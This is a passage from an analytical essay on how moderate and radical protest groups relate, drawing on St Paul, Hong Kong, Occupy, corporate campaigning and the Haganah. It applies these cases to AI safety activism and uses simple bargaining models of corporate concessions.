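| Respect a diversity of tactics | Leave the march to its organisers | Accept that others would block streets | Endless quarrels over whose methods were legitimate |
| Separate actions in time or space | Keep blockades away from the march | Stay out of the blockaders' way | Families getting caught in a police charge |
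| Keep criticism inside the movement | Not call the marchers sellouts in public | Not condemn the blockaders to reporters | Opponents playing one side off against the other |
| Oppose repression and give police no help against activists | Not inform on anyone | Not identify blockaders to the police | Activists handing each other over, as some had at earlier protests |

According to Waging Nonviolence's *What Diversity of Tactics Really Means for Occupy Wall Street* (2011), people often take "diversity of tactics" to mean condoning violence. The phrase came into use between the Seattle protests of 1999 and the Quebec protests of 2001. That reading is fair given the wording, since the first principle sets no limit on the tactics that moderates must respect and so covers petrol bombs as well as insults and sit-ins.

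The second principle had the most practical effect. Because organisers could not predict what the police would do, they rejected the system used in Quebec City and Genoa, which divided the city into zones by level of risk. They kept the permitted march free of direct action and split the area around the convention centre into seven sectors, so each group could choose in advance where to act and with whom.

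CrimethInc. reports that organisers of many kinds kept to the principles even after the convention and refused to denounce or inform on militants. This is the judgement of a participant on the side that gained most from the agreement. The permitted march was barely a tenth the size of the one at the 2004 convention in New York. CrimethInc. blames the distance from the coasts, the price of petrol, the collapse of the anti-war movement and the appeal of Barack Obama's campaign. Some people may also have stayed away because anarchists had been advertising blockades for a year, but nobody counted how many did.

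### Hong Kong in 2014 and 2019

Hong Kong's democracy movement tried both approaches within five years. In 2014, a plan for civil disobedience grew into a long street occupation, the Umbrella Movement, after police used tear gas. Its leaders insisted on nonviolence. When the occupation won no concessions, the militants, who were strongest in the Mongkok district, fell out with the moderates around Admiralty in "heated and sometimes toxic verbal quarrels", according to an article for Index on Censorship. The government waited for the two sides to wear each other down.

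Militants threw bricks at police in 2016, and courts later imprisoned some of those involved for up to seven years. Protest then dwindled, and the moderate and militant wings began to reconcile.

On 9 June 2019, about a million people marched against a bill that would have allowed Hong Kong to send suspects to mainland China for trial. That evening, the chief executive, Carrie Lam, said the bill would go ahead. Three days later, protesters surrounded the legislature and clashed with police, and on 15 June Lam suspended the bill. Lee, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of Tactical Radicalisation and Public Receptiveness*, argue that these events gave people their first reason to accept escalation. People concluded that confrontation had worked, although the march may well have helped to force the concession too.

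Protesters now made unity an explicit rule. One slogan was "no severing of ties and no splitting", and another described two brothers climbing a mountain, each making his own effort. KPBS's *In Hong Kong, Moderate And Radical Protesters Join Forces* (2019) quotes a Democratic Party lawmaker named Kwong, who did not condone violence but called protesters his friends whether they were peaceful or not. He compared the two groups to hands and feet, which feel each other's pain.

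The rule allowed a good deal of criticism. On 13 August, protesters at the airport stopped travellers from reaching their flights and detained a journalist from the mainland. Supporters argued fiercely about this on LIHKG, the movement's main online forum. A prominent post there proposed nine principles, including that protesters use no more force than a situation required and none against bystanders. The next day, some protesters returned to the airport to apologise to travellers.

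Anyone could read this argument in Hong Kong, whereas in St Paul it would have had to stay inside the movement. Hong Kong's moderates had ruled out cutting ties, but they could still say publicly that something had gone too far. The apology showed that they held a different standard, without expelling anyone.

### What the marchers said

Lee and colleagues ran 26 surveys at protests between June and December, mostly at peaceful marches and rallies, so most respondents were moderates. The Centre for Communication and Public Opinion Survey's *Research Report on Public Opinion* (2020) gives the results for all 17,233 respondents.

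At the march on 8 December, 95.8% agreed that the militants were speaking out on their behalf, and 84.4% thought of themselves as part of them. Moderates also worried less about a backlash. The share who thought radical protests could alienate the public fell from 61.2% on 17 June to 26.7% by December. The share who found radical tactics understandable when the government failed to listen rose from 69.1% in mid-June to 97.5%.

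In most of the surveys from late July to October, around 30% of these protesters said they shared the militants' goals but disapproved of their tactics. They kept marching anyway. Guilt may have been part of the reason. By December, 92% felt guilty when they watched police arresting militants, and 79.5% thought peaceful protesters owed the militants something.

Surveys of marchers miss anyone who stopped marching. Someone disgusted by petrol bombs in September was probably at home in October, which would have made the remaining marchers look more united. The telephone surveys are therefore a better test. The largest, commissioned by the city's police complaints watchdog, reached 2,008 residents in November and December. It found that 62.3% supported the movement and 18% opposed it.

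Those figures are remarkable after months of fires and vandalism, but the violence did hurt the movement's standing. Residents' view of the movement had worsened for 33.9% and improved for only 11%. Respondents also distinguished between tactics. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the acceptability of obstructing trains and government departments at 5.2, throwing petrol bombs at police at 4.16, and using force against people with different views at 3.92. More than half of those who called radical action understandable in October could name tactics they found unacceptable, according to The Independent's *Our research in Hong Kong reveals what people really think*.

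### Why the coalition held

Riots in Barcelona had reduced support for Spain's 15-M movement, so Hong Kong's different result needs explaining. The most obvious difference between the two cases is police conduct. By 9 December, Hong Kong police had reportedly fired 16,000 canisters of tear gas. Militants moved through residential districts, where police could hardly tell them from moderates and local residents. Of the marchers surveyed on 8 December, 69% had experienced tear gas at a protest and 52.2% had seen police fire it near their homes.

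Marchers who had experienced more police violence were more accepting of radical tactics (a correlation of 0.40). The causation could run either way, because people who already accepted such tactics may have gone to the protests where police used most force. *Turning a blind eye?* (Kang and Yuen, 2026) avoids this problem with an experiment that randomly varied the protesters' tactics, the police response and the issue in the accounts people read. People were more likely to endorse protesters' violence, with no criticism in public or private, when it followed police repression than when police had shown restraint. Agreeing with the protesters' goals had a smaller effect, making people somewhat more likely to keep their disapproval to themselves.

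The moderates' tolerance began before the night of 21 July, which many accounts treat as a turning point. That night, suspected gangsters attacked protesters and passengers at Yuen Long station, and police took nearly 40 minutes to arrive. The attack destroyed a great deal of trust in the police. But at the march earlier that day, the share who feared that radical protests would alienate the public had already fallen to 33.1%, from 54.9% on 1 July.

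A second explanation is that many young protesters had no part in the old feuds. This is only partly convincing, since in most surveys between 50% and 70% of marchers had joined the 2014 protests. They remembered the split and deliberately avoided another. Lee (2020), in *Solidarity in the Anti-Extradition Bill movement in Hong Kong*, calls the result an "ethics of solidarity" and stresses that it had limits.

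The movement also began with public support, and by early June polls showed that opponents of the bill clearly outnumbered its supporters. Militants then escalated from bricks in June to petrol bombs in August and vandalised shops in September, which left supporters time to argue over each step before the next. By the end of the year, supporters' refusal to disavow militants was weakening. On 11 November, a protester set fire to a 57-year-old man who had confronted people vandalising a metro station, and many supporters condemned the attack.

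### Disapproving in private

In *Tolerant Solidarity With Violent Protesters*, Samson Yuen (2023) tested how far the moderates' silence reflected what they believed. He ran a survey experiment on people who had taken part in the 2019 protests, varying three features of a violent incident that were each likely to divide the movement: whether the protesters had started it, whether it physically hurt someone, and whether its targets were counter-protesters. He then compared participants' moral judgement of the violence with their support for denouncing it publicly.

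These features made participants more likely to disapprove morally but had less effect on their support for public denunciation. Yuen concludes that protesters partly hid their real views to keep the movement together, and he calls this "tolerant solidarity".

The finding gives reason to doubt the marchers' near-unanimity, since someone who hides her disapproval from other protesters may also hide it from an interviewer in the middle of a march. It also points to a practical weakness in any rule of silence, because outsiders can't tell silence from consent. The militants can't easily tell either, and may overestimate their support.

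### The crackdown

In September 2019, the government announced it would withdraw the extradition bill, but the movement won none of its larger demands. By the second half of 2020, pandemic restrictions, mass prosecutions and a new National Security Law had ended the movement. Six years after the protests, Made in China Journal's *Hong Kong in Protest, Redux* describes democracy activists and legislators in jail or exile and a ban on the song protesters had treated as their anthem.

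In *Message to Hong Kong Partisans*, Tan (2019) urged moderates in November 2019 to break with the radicals, after protesters occupied a university where some 8,000 petrol bombs were later reportedly found. There is some evidence that the violence made repression easier. *Tolerating violence*, an analysis of more than a million tweets from the period, found that violent protests did not reduce support for the protesters or increase support for the government, but did reduce opposition to violent repression. Tweets are a poor sample of Hong Kong's population, but the result suggests that a movement can stay popular while the public becomes less opposed to repressing it. Surveys that measure only support would miss this.

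Restraint had not protected the moderates before, though. In April 2019, a court convicted nine leaders of the Umbrella Movement, which had insisted on nonviolence, and four of them went to prison. NDI's *Slow Fade* attributes the security law to concern about the democrats' electoral success as well as to the protests. Prosecutors later used the law against 47 people over an unofficial primary election, one of the movement's most moderate tactics. The government would probably have acted even if the moderates had split from the radicals.

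The moderates' silence may have done more harm by leaving nobody to negotiate. *Solidarity and Implications of a Leaderless Movement in Hong Kong* (Lai and Sing, 2020) lists the lack of legitimate representatives among the movement's risks. Moderates who had promised never to split could not offer to stop the petrol bombs in exchange for an inquiry into the police. But the movement had no leaders the militants would have obeyed, and publicly breaking with the militants would not have produced any.

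The crackdown therefore shows that unity and public support were not enough to win against Beijing, but it provides very little evidence about whether disavowal would have worked better.

### Hedges against Graeber

The clearest argument about public denunciation came from the American Occupy movement, whose members camped in city squares in 2011 to protest against economic inequality. On 28 January 2012, about 2,000 people in Oakland, California, tried to take over a disused convention centre. Police fired tear gas and arrested more than 400 people, some of whom had thrown rocks.

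Nine days later, the journalist Chris Hedges published *The Cancer in Occupy*, a column attacking the black bloc, protesters who dress in black, hide their faces and sometimes destroy property. He argued that Occupy had frightened the authorities because it was peaceful enough for parents with pushchairs and appealed even to people inside the system. Vandalism, he argued, scared those people off and gave the police an excuse. He wrote that under "diversity of tactics", a handful of hooligans could discredit thousands of marchers. He wanted to win over the wider public and anyone with a conscience "within the structures of power", including police officers, because their doubts would divide the authorities.

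The anthropologist David Graeber, who had helped plan the original occupation in New York, replied in an open letter, *Concerning the Violent Peace-Police*. He pointed out that a black bloc is a tactic people adopt for a day, so there is no organisation to expel. He had marched in black blocs himself and had helped choose Occupy's nonviolent strategy. He thought Hedges' language was dangerous because if activists describe other activists as a malevolent cancer that nobody can reason with, someone will eventually hand them over to the police or attack them. He said self-appointed "peace police" had already done so. He also argued that imposing a code backfires, because militants break away and act without telling anyone.

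Hedges and Graeber both expected the police to attack a peaceful movement, but they disagreed about whether anyone would notice that it was peaceful. Hedges thought that when police beat people who had plainly done nothing, the public would be shocked and officials would waver. Graeber thought that American news media would repeat the police version whatever the protesters did, and pointed out that the almost entirely nonviolent camp in New York had not been spared.

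Graeber was stronger on the facts. Hedges had written that a black bloc smashed a locally owned coffee shop, but Graeber cited a report that the shop belonged to a chain and that the person who damaged it was not wearing black. A group that denounces others within days of an event will often rely on reports like the one Hedges used.

Graeber's best-known example is less convincing. He said that Gandhi opposed murder but would not denounce an Indian nationalist who had shot a British official, saying the man was "drunk with a mad idea". With those words, Gandhi was already publicly rejecting the act. He separated himself from violence again in 1922, when he suspended his whole campaign of non-cooperation after a crowd burned a police station at Chauri Chaura with officers inside.

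Graeber advised moderates to state their own principles, show what solidarity they could, avoid people they could not support, and keep attention on the authorities' violence. Stating their own principles is close to saying "Not our method", so he differed less in practice from a careful critic of violence than the tone of the exchange suggests. To close the remaining gap, Hedges would have had to drop his contempt for the people involved, and Graeber would have had to accept plain condemnation of some acts.

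### What AI safety groups would be missing

Hong Kong's protesters shared an opponent, but AI safety groups disagree about whether they have one, and a rule against splitting is hard to keep when one side sees the other side's target as a partner. Some moderates advise AI companies or have friends who work at them, and one of the protesters outside Anthropic in November said they liked the people inside.

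AI protesters have not faced state violence comparable to Hong Kong's either. Police have arrested people for blocking doors, but those arrests are unlikely to make moderates sympathise with radicals, let alone excuse an attack on an engineer. This could change if police badly injured a peaceful protester. Kang and Yuen's experiment suggests that sharing the protesters' goals has a weaker effect than state violence. Even if most people came to want slower AI development, many would still disapprove of violence but say less about it.

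AI safety groups also could not rely on the kind of broad prior support that Hong Kong's militants had. Huge numbers of Hong Kong residents had already marched, and they could judge each new tactic against what they had seen themselves. People may be uneasy about AI without having joined anything or formed a view of any group. If an AI protester committed a violent act, most people would be hearing about the movement for the first time.

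The biggest difference between Hong Kong and AI safety is what moderates stand to lose. Hong Kong's government had ignored a million marchers, so moderates gave up little influence over it by standing with militants. An AI safety group may have a testing bill in committee and a researcher at an AI company who returns its calls. Hedges' concern for people inside the structures of power fits that group's situation much better than Graeber's assumption that the authorities will be hostile whatever anyone does.

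These gaps matter most for violence. Hong Kong's coalition needed so much help because it had to survive protesters' use of petrol bombs. A moderate group that stays silent about a sit-in asks far less of its audience, and the St Paul coalition apparently managed it without mass support. The separation rule is especially easy to borrow. If the imaginary Safety Forum holds its vigil on Tuesday and Halt blocks the entrance on Thursday, nobody at the vigil has to answer for the blockade. A Hong Kong-style apology would be riskier, because apologising to the company's staff for Halt's blockade would imply that the Forum shared responsibility for it.

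On harsh speech, the St Paul rule would restrain the radicals at least as much as the moderates. The Forum would have to stop rebuking activists in public, and the activists would have to stop calling other safety advocates sellouts. Holly Elmore regards such callouts as part of her work, so she would be unlikely to agree to the rule.

No AI safety group could safely accept the fourth principle as written. When Stop AI feared that Sam Kirchner might attack AI company staff, it went to the police, which a strict reading of the principle would forbid. Any agreement would need an exception for threats to people, and it would help the Forum to publish it. If the Forum has already said "We don't comment on other groups' peaceful protests, and we report threats of violence," a legislator's aide has some way to interpret its silence the next time someone blocks a door.

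## Does planned good-cop–bad-cop coordination work?

The groups in St Paul agreed to stay out of each other's way, but none of them promised to call off a blockade in return for a concession. Good-cop–bad-cop coordination includes that kind of promise, along with an agreed division of labour.

Planned coordination can work if the radicals want something limited and will reliably stop once they get it, but few radicals fit that description. Most of the successes people cite involved no agreement, and a well-documented alliance between armed groups in British-ruled Palestine broke down within a year. A moderate AI safety group would probably do better to organise lawful protests openly than to make a secret arrangement about a blockade.

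### What a concession buys

Suppose Halt keeps blocking an AI company's entrance, and the Safety Forum asks the company to publish its safety tests before each release. Let *D* be the cost to the company if the disruption goes on. The chance that it goes on is *p*₀ if the company refuses and *p*₁ if it gives in. Refusing costs *p*₀*D* on average. Giving in costs *C*, the price of the concession, plus *p*₁*D* for disruption that may happen anyway. The company does better by giving in when *C* + *p*₁*D* is less than *p*₀*D*, which is the same as

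*C* < *D*(*p*₀ − *p*₁).

The table applies this to some invented cases.

| Situation | *D* | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt will probably stop if the company publishes | $10 million | 80% | 30% | $5 million |
| The same, with blockades twice as costly | $20 million | 80% | 30% | $10 million |
| Halt will carry on whatever the company does | $20 million | 80% | 80% | Nothing |
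| Halt is losing interest anyway | $10 million | 35% | 30% | $0.5 million |
| Giving in would encourage more protesters | $10 million | 50% | 70% | Less than nothing |

Radicals tend to concentrate on raising *D*, but the third row shows that a costlier blockade gains nothing if it will continue whether or not the company concedes. The company's incentive to concede depends on the difference between *p*₀ and *p*₁, which a moderate group might increase by persuading the company that the blockades will stop if it does.

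If the Forum says it has no influence over Halt, the company has no reason to think a deal with the Forum will end the blockades. But if the Forum says it can get Halt to stop, the company will ask why it didn't do so last week. If the company decides the Forum is behind the blockades, it may call its lawyers, and may also expect another blockade whenever the Forum wants something else. So evidence that Halt listens to the Forum could *raise* the company's estimate of *p*₁.

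The Forum can avoid this if the radicals announce their own terms. Callender did this in his hunger strike outside Anthropic, so no moderate group had to vouch for him. But he promised to end only his own strike, so Anthropic could have met his terms and still faced a blockade by somebody else the next day.

Coordination also works better if the radicals' demands are close to the moderates'. Halt might stop protesting after winning a testing law if that is all it wants, but not if it wants AI development to end. A radical ally with disruptive tactics is therefore more useful in bargaining if its demand is modest rather than sweeping. Moderates may lose little public support by choosing an ally with a modest demand, since Simpson and colleagues found that the radicals' demands made no significant difference to how people saw the moderates.

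### The tough one goes first

Psychologists have tested the tactic in negotiations between individuals. Hilty and Carnevale (1993), in *Black-Hat/White-Hat Strategy in Bilateral Negotiation*, had students bargain against opponents whose behaviour the researchers controlled. Some opponents stayed tough or stayed cooperative throughout, while others switched from one to the other. Students conceded the most to opponents who started tough and then turned cooperative.

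*Working Together but in Opposition* (Brodt and Tuchinsky, 2000) studied two-person teams in which one partner was hostile and the other friendly. Order mattered here too, and the pair was more persuasive when the bad cop went first. This makes sense because a friendly offer is a relief after a hostile one, while hostility after a friendly offer looks like withdrawing it.

The tactic should also work less well once the target recognises it. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, on its *tough negotiator* page, offers to teach people to identify and defuse it. An AI company's lawyers and government affairs staff are more likely to have had such training than students in a laboratory experiment.

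The Forum benefits most from the contrast with Halt if it asks the company for a meeting on the afternoon of Halt's blockade, but that is also when it looks most like Halt's partner. If it waits a month, it looks more independent, but the company may have stopped worrying.

The experiments also can't show that a real bad cop will stop when the good cop asks, which is the hardest part of the problem. Two negotiators on one team want the same deal, so the bad cop has no reason to keep going once they accept it. The Forum and Halt, however, are separate organisations, and Halt's members may regard the Forum's deal as a betrayal. The laboratory results are still decent evidence that a change from hostility to friendliness makes people concede more.

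### Bidding for protection

Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, modeled separate campaign groups that pressure companies. Two invented companies, Adcom and Tracker, can identify internet users for advertisers. A moderate group, PrivacyPlus, works with one of them and gives it a privacy seal worth $20. A confrontational group, Stryker, then drives advertisers away from the other company until it adopts privacy protections that cost it as much as the campaign would.

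Each company bids for the partnership by offering to give up some revenue to protect privacy. If Stryker can do $30 of harm, the losing company ends up $30 worse off. A company that wins with a bid of $50 gains $20 from the seal, so it also ends up $30 worse off. Both companies are therefore willing to bid up to $50, and competition pushes them to that amount. If *r* is the value of the seal and *h* is the harm Stryker can do, each company bids *r* + *h*. When the harm rises to $45, the bid rises to $65.

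PrivacyPlus thus gains whenever Stryker gets stronger, even though PrivacyPlus threatens nobody itself, so it may benefit from funding Stryker. In the model, a first contribution of $10 raises the harm from $30 to $45, and PrivacyPlus gets $15 more from its partner. A second $10 raises the harm by only $7, so it is worthwhile only if PrivacyPlus also counts the extra $7 that Stryker wins from the other company.

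The researchers then had people play these roles online and got 837 usable responses. Of the 161 people who played PrivacyPlus, 109 gave Stryker money. Those who said they cared about what both groups achieved gave $11.20 on average, compared with $4.70 for those who said they cared only about their own group's results. Nothing in their instructions said that funding Stryker would bring better offers, so many evidently worked this out themselves.

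The companies' bids rose with the harm, as predicted, but the researchers dropped anyone who lowered a bid when the harm went up, so the average could only rise or stay the same. They also said that the experiment was meant to measure the behaviour the model assumes, not to test the model. How extreme people thought the two groups were had little influence on the bidding or the funding, which helps to separate bargaining from the contrast effect. The players were responding to money, and the moderates could profit from a threat without seeming less extreme by comparison.

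The model assumes that Stryker never attacks the company PrivacyPlus has chosen, which makes the partnership unusually valuable. If Stryker attacked the partner with probability *p*₁, each company would bid only *r* + *h*(1 − *p*₁), where *r* is the value of the seal and *h* is the harm from an attack. With $30 of harm and an even chance of attack, the bid falls from $50 to $35. If the attack is certain, the bid falls to $20, the value of the seal alone, and PrivacyPlus gains nothing from Stryker's existence.

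Baron and colleagues recognise that, in practice, working with one activist group often gives a company only partial protection from others. After Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) in 2005, some environmental campaigners may have eased off, but union-backed campaigners kept targeting the company over its treatment of unions. Staples, an office supplies chain, agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor a paper supplier's promise to protect Indonesian forests, but the Rainforest Action Network criticised the arrangement and protested at Staples' shops.

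The model also assumes that PrivacyPlus pays Stryker privately. The companies know how much Stryker can spend, but not where the money came from. In practice, a company that discovered it was paying for protection to the group that had funded the attack could take the evidence to a reporter, and possibly to court.

Moderates and radicals can be coordinated without dealing with each other directly. Baron and colleagues point out that donors can do this by dividing their grants among different kinds of group. In 2013, the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network, over $100,000 each to EDF and Greenpeace, and $451,700 to the Sierra Club. The grants don't show that Tides planned to coordinate these groups, since a donor who simply cared about forests might have made the same grants.

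### Good cops and bad cops in business

There is little real-world evidence to check the model against. *The Radical Flank Revisited* notes that most of what researchers know about radical flanks comes from campaigns to change government policy, and that few studies look at campaigns against companies. Case histories are more plentiful, and the economist Thomas Lyon collected many of them. Greenpeace, the Rainforest Action Network, EDF and the World Wildlife Fund each described their own methods for his 2010 book, according to Resources' *Good Cop/Bad Cop*.

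Lyon summarised some of the cases in Resources' *The Environmental Movement Good Cops and Bad Cops*. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned for two years against the hardware chain Home Depot for selling wood from old forests. In 1999, the company said it would phase out wood from endangered forests by 2002. A Greenpeace campaign persuaded Kimberly-Clark to stop making tissue paper from untouched Canadian forests. EDF, one of the good cops, worked with McDonald's to get rid of its polystyrene burger boxes.

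These cases show that confrontation and partnership can each succeed, but they don't clearly show that agreeing to combine them works. Home Depot and Kimberly-Clark gave in to the groups pressing them, without needing a friendlier group to deal with. The burger boxes come closest to planned coordination, because grassroots campaigners had spent several years attacking McDonald's over them before EDF began talks with the company. But the campaigners had not appointed EDF to settle on their behalf, and EDF got much of the credit.

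Lyon also explains why a company might distrust a campaign group's promise to leave it alone. Campaigners have learned that companies that show a desire to change make good targets. Once a company has improved, a group may promise not to come back, but it has reason to keep that promise only if another company has become a better target. Lyon concludes that companies must either accept a string of further demands or earn a reputation for never giving in. For such a company, *p*₁ may be higher than *p*₀.

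In the privacy experiment, by contrast, when participants playing Stryker could choose how much to spend against each company, they spent about $12 against Adcom, which already had a basic privacy policy, and about $21 against Tracker, which had none. If real campaigners did the same, companies could reduce the pressure they face by improving early. The protests against Anthropic in November 2026 fit Lyon's account better, since its chief executive had called for slower AI development only two months earlier. But the company was also going public that week, which would have attracted protesters whatever he had said.

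Companies can usually tell cooperative groups from confrontational ones. Baron and colleagues cite a survey of the business panel run by GreenBiz, a publisher on corporate sustainability, which placed EDF and the World Wildlife Fund among the "Trusted Partners" and the Rainforest Action Network among "The Uninvited". Greenpeace, which had campaigned against one paper company and was helping to monitor another's supplier, fell between them. A single group can sometimes play both good cop and bad cop. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's for nine years on how its suppliers treated chickens, then launched a "McCruelty" campaign against the company in 2009, when they couldn't agree on slaughter methods. PETA's threat was credible because PETA would carry it out itself, and it could also promise to stop.

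### A division of labour that nobody planned

Planned coordination requires an agreement, even an informal one, about who will do what. In an unplanned division of labour, radicals and moderates each do what they would have done anyway, and one side happens to help the other. The moderates can truthfully say they had no part in the disruption, but they have no authority to offer an end to it as part of a deal.

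Earth First! and the Sierra Club are the usual example. Dave Foreman, a former lobbyist for the Wilderness Society, helped found Earth First! in 1980, partly so that its uncompromising demands would make groups like the Sierra Club look moderate. David Brower, who had once run the Sierra Club, liked to joke that he had founded one group after another to make the previous one look reasonable, and that Earth First! was now doing the same for him. Both men wanted this contrast, but the Sierra Club had not agreed to any plan. It could bargain with a timber company while Earth First! members sat in the trees, and could honestly say it had no power to bring them down.

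It also had no power over anything else they did. Some Earth First! activists advocated driving metal spikes into trees to make them dangerous to saw. In 1987, a spiked log shattered a saw blade at a California mill and badly injured a worker, George Alexander. Nobody established who had driven the spike, but Earth First! had promoted the tactic and got much of the blame. Activists in northern California renounced spiking in 1990.

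Charles Dobson, a Canadian writer on community organising, advised moderates to denounce extremists publicly while quietly encouraging them, which stops short of joint planning. The denunciation fits the Austrian evidence on distancing. The encouragement looks unwise, even setting aside whether it is right to deceive the target. It gives a moderate group no authority to tell extremists to stop, so it can't lower *p*₁, and it leaves a trail of phone calls and messages that could make the denunciation look like a lie. The group would run most of the risk of joint planning without the authority over extremists that joint planning might provide.

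The climate protesters of Just Stop Oil thought a good deal about radical flanks, but they don't seem to have agreed a plan with moderates. Waging Nonviolence's *The method behind Just Stop Oil’s madness* draws on interviews with 12 members. Some described an early plan to force ministers to respond within a day or so by having 3,000 people occupy the 12 oil terminals that supplied most of Britain's petrol. The plan had no separate good cop. Its moderate element was the demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, which members thought the government could feasibly grant. One supporter expected people to "hate the messenger" but understand the message.

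The terminal blockades got little coverage, and the group turned to throwing soup and blocking motorways. Members then began to describe the flank effect differently, as a contrast between themselves and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. One had read research, published after the M25 blockade, which found that it moved people towards those two groups. None of the members described a moderate group that had agreed to use the disruption to negotiate a deal.

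Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, an older group that had also specialised in getting arrested, divided roles more loosely. Extinction Rebellion announced at the end of 2022 that it would shift to larger and less disruptive protests, and 30,000 people came to its gathering in Parliament Square in April 2023. Hames (2025) argues in *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* that Extinction Rebellion could moderate because Just Stop Oil, which involved many of the same people, was already carrying out the protests that led to arrests.

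The Labour government elected in 2024 adopted the policy of no new licences, and Just Stop Oil claimed victory. This doesn't prove that a feasible demand and an unpopular messenger are enough, because other groups told Hames that they had helped to win the policy too. Some also said Just Stop Oil's belligerence had made it politically harder for the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, to act. If they were right, the disruption had raised *C* as well as *D*, because a minister who gives protesters what they want may look as if he has surrendered to them. A good cop might have helped by giving Miliband somebody else to agree with. By the time the policy was adopted, several of Just Stop Oil's leading members were in prison.

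### The Haganah's three policies

The Haganah's history is a rare test of how much control a moderate group can get over radical ones. The Haganah was the largest Jewish armed organisation in British-ruled Palestine, and it answered to the Jewish Agency, which represented the Jewish community in dealings with Britain. Two smaller groups, the Irgun and Lehi, were more violent. Within two years, the Haganah suppressed the radicals, allied with them and then broke with them. It was itself armed, so it was moderate only by comparison, and its history is not a model for dealing with violent people today.

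In November 1944, Lehi assassinated Lord Moyne, a British minister, in Cairo. The Haganah responded with a campaign called the Saison ("hunting season"), seizing and interrogating members of the Irgun, which had been in revolt against Britain since February. The Jewish Agency gave the British hundreds of names. Lehi largely escaped, reportedly because it had agreed to suspend its attacks. The Irgun's commander, Menachem Begin, ordered his followers not to retaliate, and its attacks nearly stopped for some months. Many Jews in Palestine hated to see Jews handing over other Jews, and the Haganah wound down the campaign in 1945.

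The Saison reduced violence but gained nothing in bargaining, since Britain kept its strict limits on Jewish immigration. The condition for a concession helps explain why. By suppressing the Irgun, the Haganah lowered *p*₀ along with *p*₁, so Britain got less violence without having to concede anything. The Haganah still had good reason to stop people who kill, as anyone would, whether or not it won a concession.

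In the autumn of 1945, after Britain's new Labour government kept the immigration limits, the Haganah allied with the Irgun and Lehi to form the Jewish Resistance Movement. The Haganah's command could approve or veto most of the smaller groups' operations. The three groups attacked the railways together in November, and the Haganah blew up bridges linking Palestine to its neighbours the following June. On 29 June 1946, British troops raided the Jewish Agency and arrested about 2,700 people across the country. They seized documents that tied the Agency's leaders to the attacks, so the Agency could no longer plausibly deny involvement.

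The Haganah had approved an Irgun plan to bomb the King David Hotel in Jerusalem, which housed British government offices. After the June raids, the head of the Haganah's command asked Begin to postpone it. The Irgun went ahead on 22 July and killed 91 people, including Britons, Arabs and Jews. It said it had telephoned a warning. The Jewish Agency condemned the bombing, and the alliance collapsed within weeks. The Irgun and Lehi carried on without the Haganah.

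The Haganah seemed well placed to act as the good cop. It was much larger than its partners, could veto their operations, and had recently shown that it could hunt them down. But it could not delay an operation it had already approved. Once the Irgun thought the moment had come, it could ignore the veto and lose only an alliance it was prepared to do without. After that, Britain would have been foolish to make concessions in return for a promise of quiet from the Haganah. Britain did leave Palestine in 1948, but the burden of staying, American pressure and the plight of Jewish refugees all contributed, so its departure doesn't show whether the alliance was worthwhile.

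Peaceful groups can lose control in the same way, though with much less terrible results. Halt might promise the Forum that its blockade will end at noon, then vote at noon to stay all night. Volunteers who decide by consensus are even less able to keep such a promise than an underground army with a commander.

### Could AI companies say yes?

Some people in AI safety like a division of labour between moderates and radicals, though usually an unplanned one. One commenter, who doubts that PauseAI's policy would help, argued that every successful nonviolent campaign he knew of had an activist fringe that it disavowed. He intended to stay in the "sensible" AI safety movement and wanted it to keep its distance from activists, but he did not want the activists to disappear. He reasoned that the authorities will ignore a polite movement if they can do so without consequences.

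The history he cited depended partly on the threat of violence, which no safety group should want to rely on. Another commenter pointed out that he had also wrongly classed Martin Luther King as polite rather than disruptive. King led illegal sit-ins and marches, and wrote that their purpose was to create a crisis that would force people to negotiate. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, his campaign suspended its demonstrations as part of a settlement with the city's white business leaders, an offer he could make because the demonstrations were his own.

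That suggests a better arrangement for lawful protest. The Forum could organise a picket under its own name, announce that it will end when the company publishes its safety tests, and end it then. It would have nothing to hide and no ally to control, so the bind over *p*₁ would disappear. But it might lose some access to the company. A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning thought that radicals prepare an audience for moderate persuasion and that the two approaches could work as a pincer. But he admitted that, as an activist, he struggled to have a real conversation with people at the leading AI companies.

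Nonviolent lawbreaking is harder to use as a bargaining chip, because the Forum can't claim Halt's blockade as its own and remain a moderate group. The most it can safely do is ask Halt to publish its own terms for ending the blockade. Harsh speech is also a poor bargaining chip, because if activists offered to stop calling a company's staff murderers in return for a test report, nobody would believe they had meant the accusation.

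What AI companies can grant depends mostly on *C*. Suppose a year of pickets and peaceful blockades would cost a company $20 million, and a deal would cut the chance that they continue from 80% to 30%. The deal is then worth $10 million to the company, so it would be willing to publish a safety test that cost it $2 million. But suppose a three-month delay to a new model would cost it $1 billion, much of it in customers lost to rivals. The protests would have to cost the company $2 billion, a hundred times as much as they do, to make the delay worthwhile. These figures are invented, but a gap like this is why asking a company for a test report is so different from asking it for a halt. PauseAI campaigned for something closer to a test report when it accused Google DeepMind of breaking its voluntary commitments on testing.

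A company could agree to more if its rivals had to do the same. Banks provide a hopeful precedent. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup for financing projects that threatened forests and indigenous peoples. According to Baron and colleagues, Citigroup then joined three other banks in setting up the Equator Principles, a set of standards for such projects, which 80 banks in 34 countries were following a decade later. An AI company could similarly promise to delay a model if named competitors did too, and it would give up little unless they agreed. But a bank that lends a bit more carefully can still make a good profit, while an AI company that keeps to an agreement may fall behind one that cheats, so someone would have to check that all the companies were complying.

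The good cop also risks criticism for endorsing its partner. In the privacy model, the moderate group rewards its partner with a seal of approval, and AI companies might value such a seal highly. The Sierra Club was widely criticized for endorsing a line of Clorox cleaning products and receiving 5% of the revenue. Resources mentions a further worry, that an endorsement can raise sales so much that total pollution goes up even though each bottle is cleaner. A safety group that praised an AI company for publishing its tests could have the same problem if the praise brought in customers whose money paid for a faster and more dangerous model.

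## What do links with radicals cost, and can they be denied?

A secret deal over a blockade could also lead to a lawsuit. American law protects a group that shares a cause with lawbreakers, but it gives much less protection to one that helped them. Even a group with a good defence can spend years proving it, and funders and companies can turn against a group on far less evidence than a court would need. A denial therefore has to be true, and it mainly persuades people who are willing to check it.

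### When a court can make a group pay

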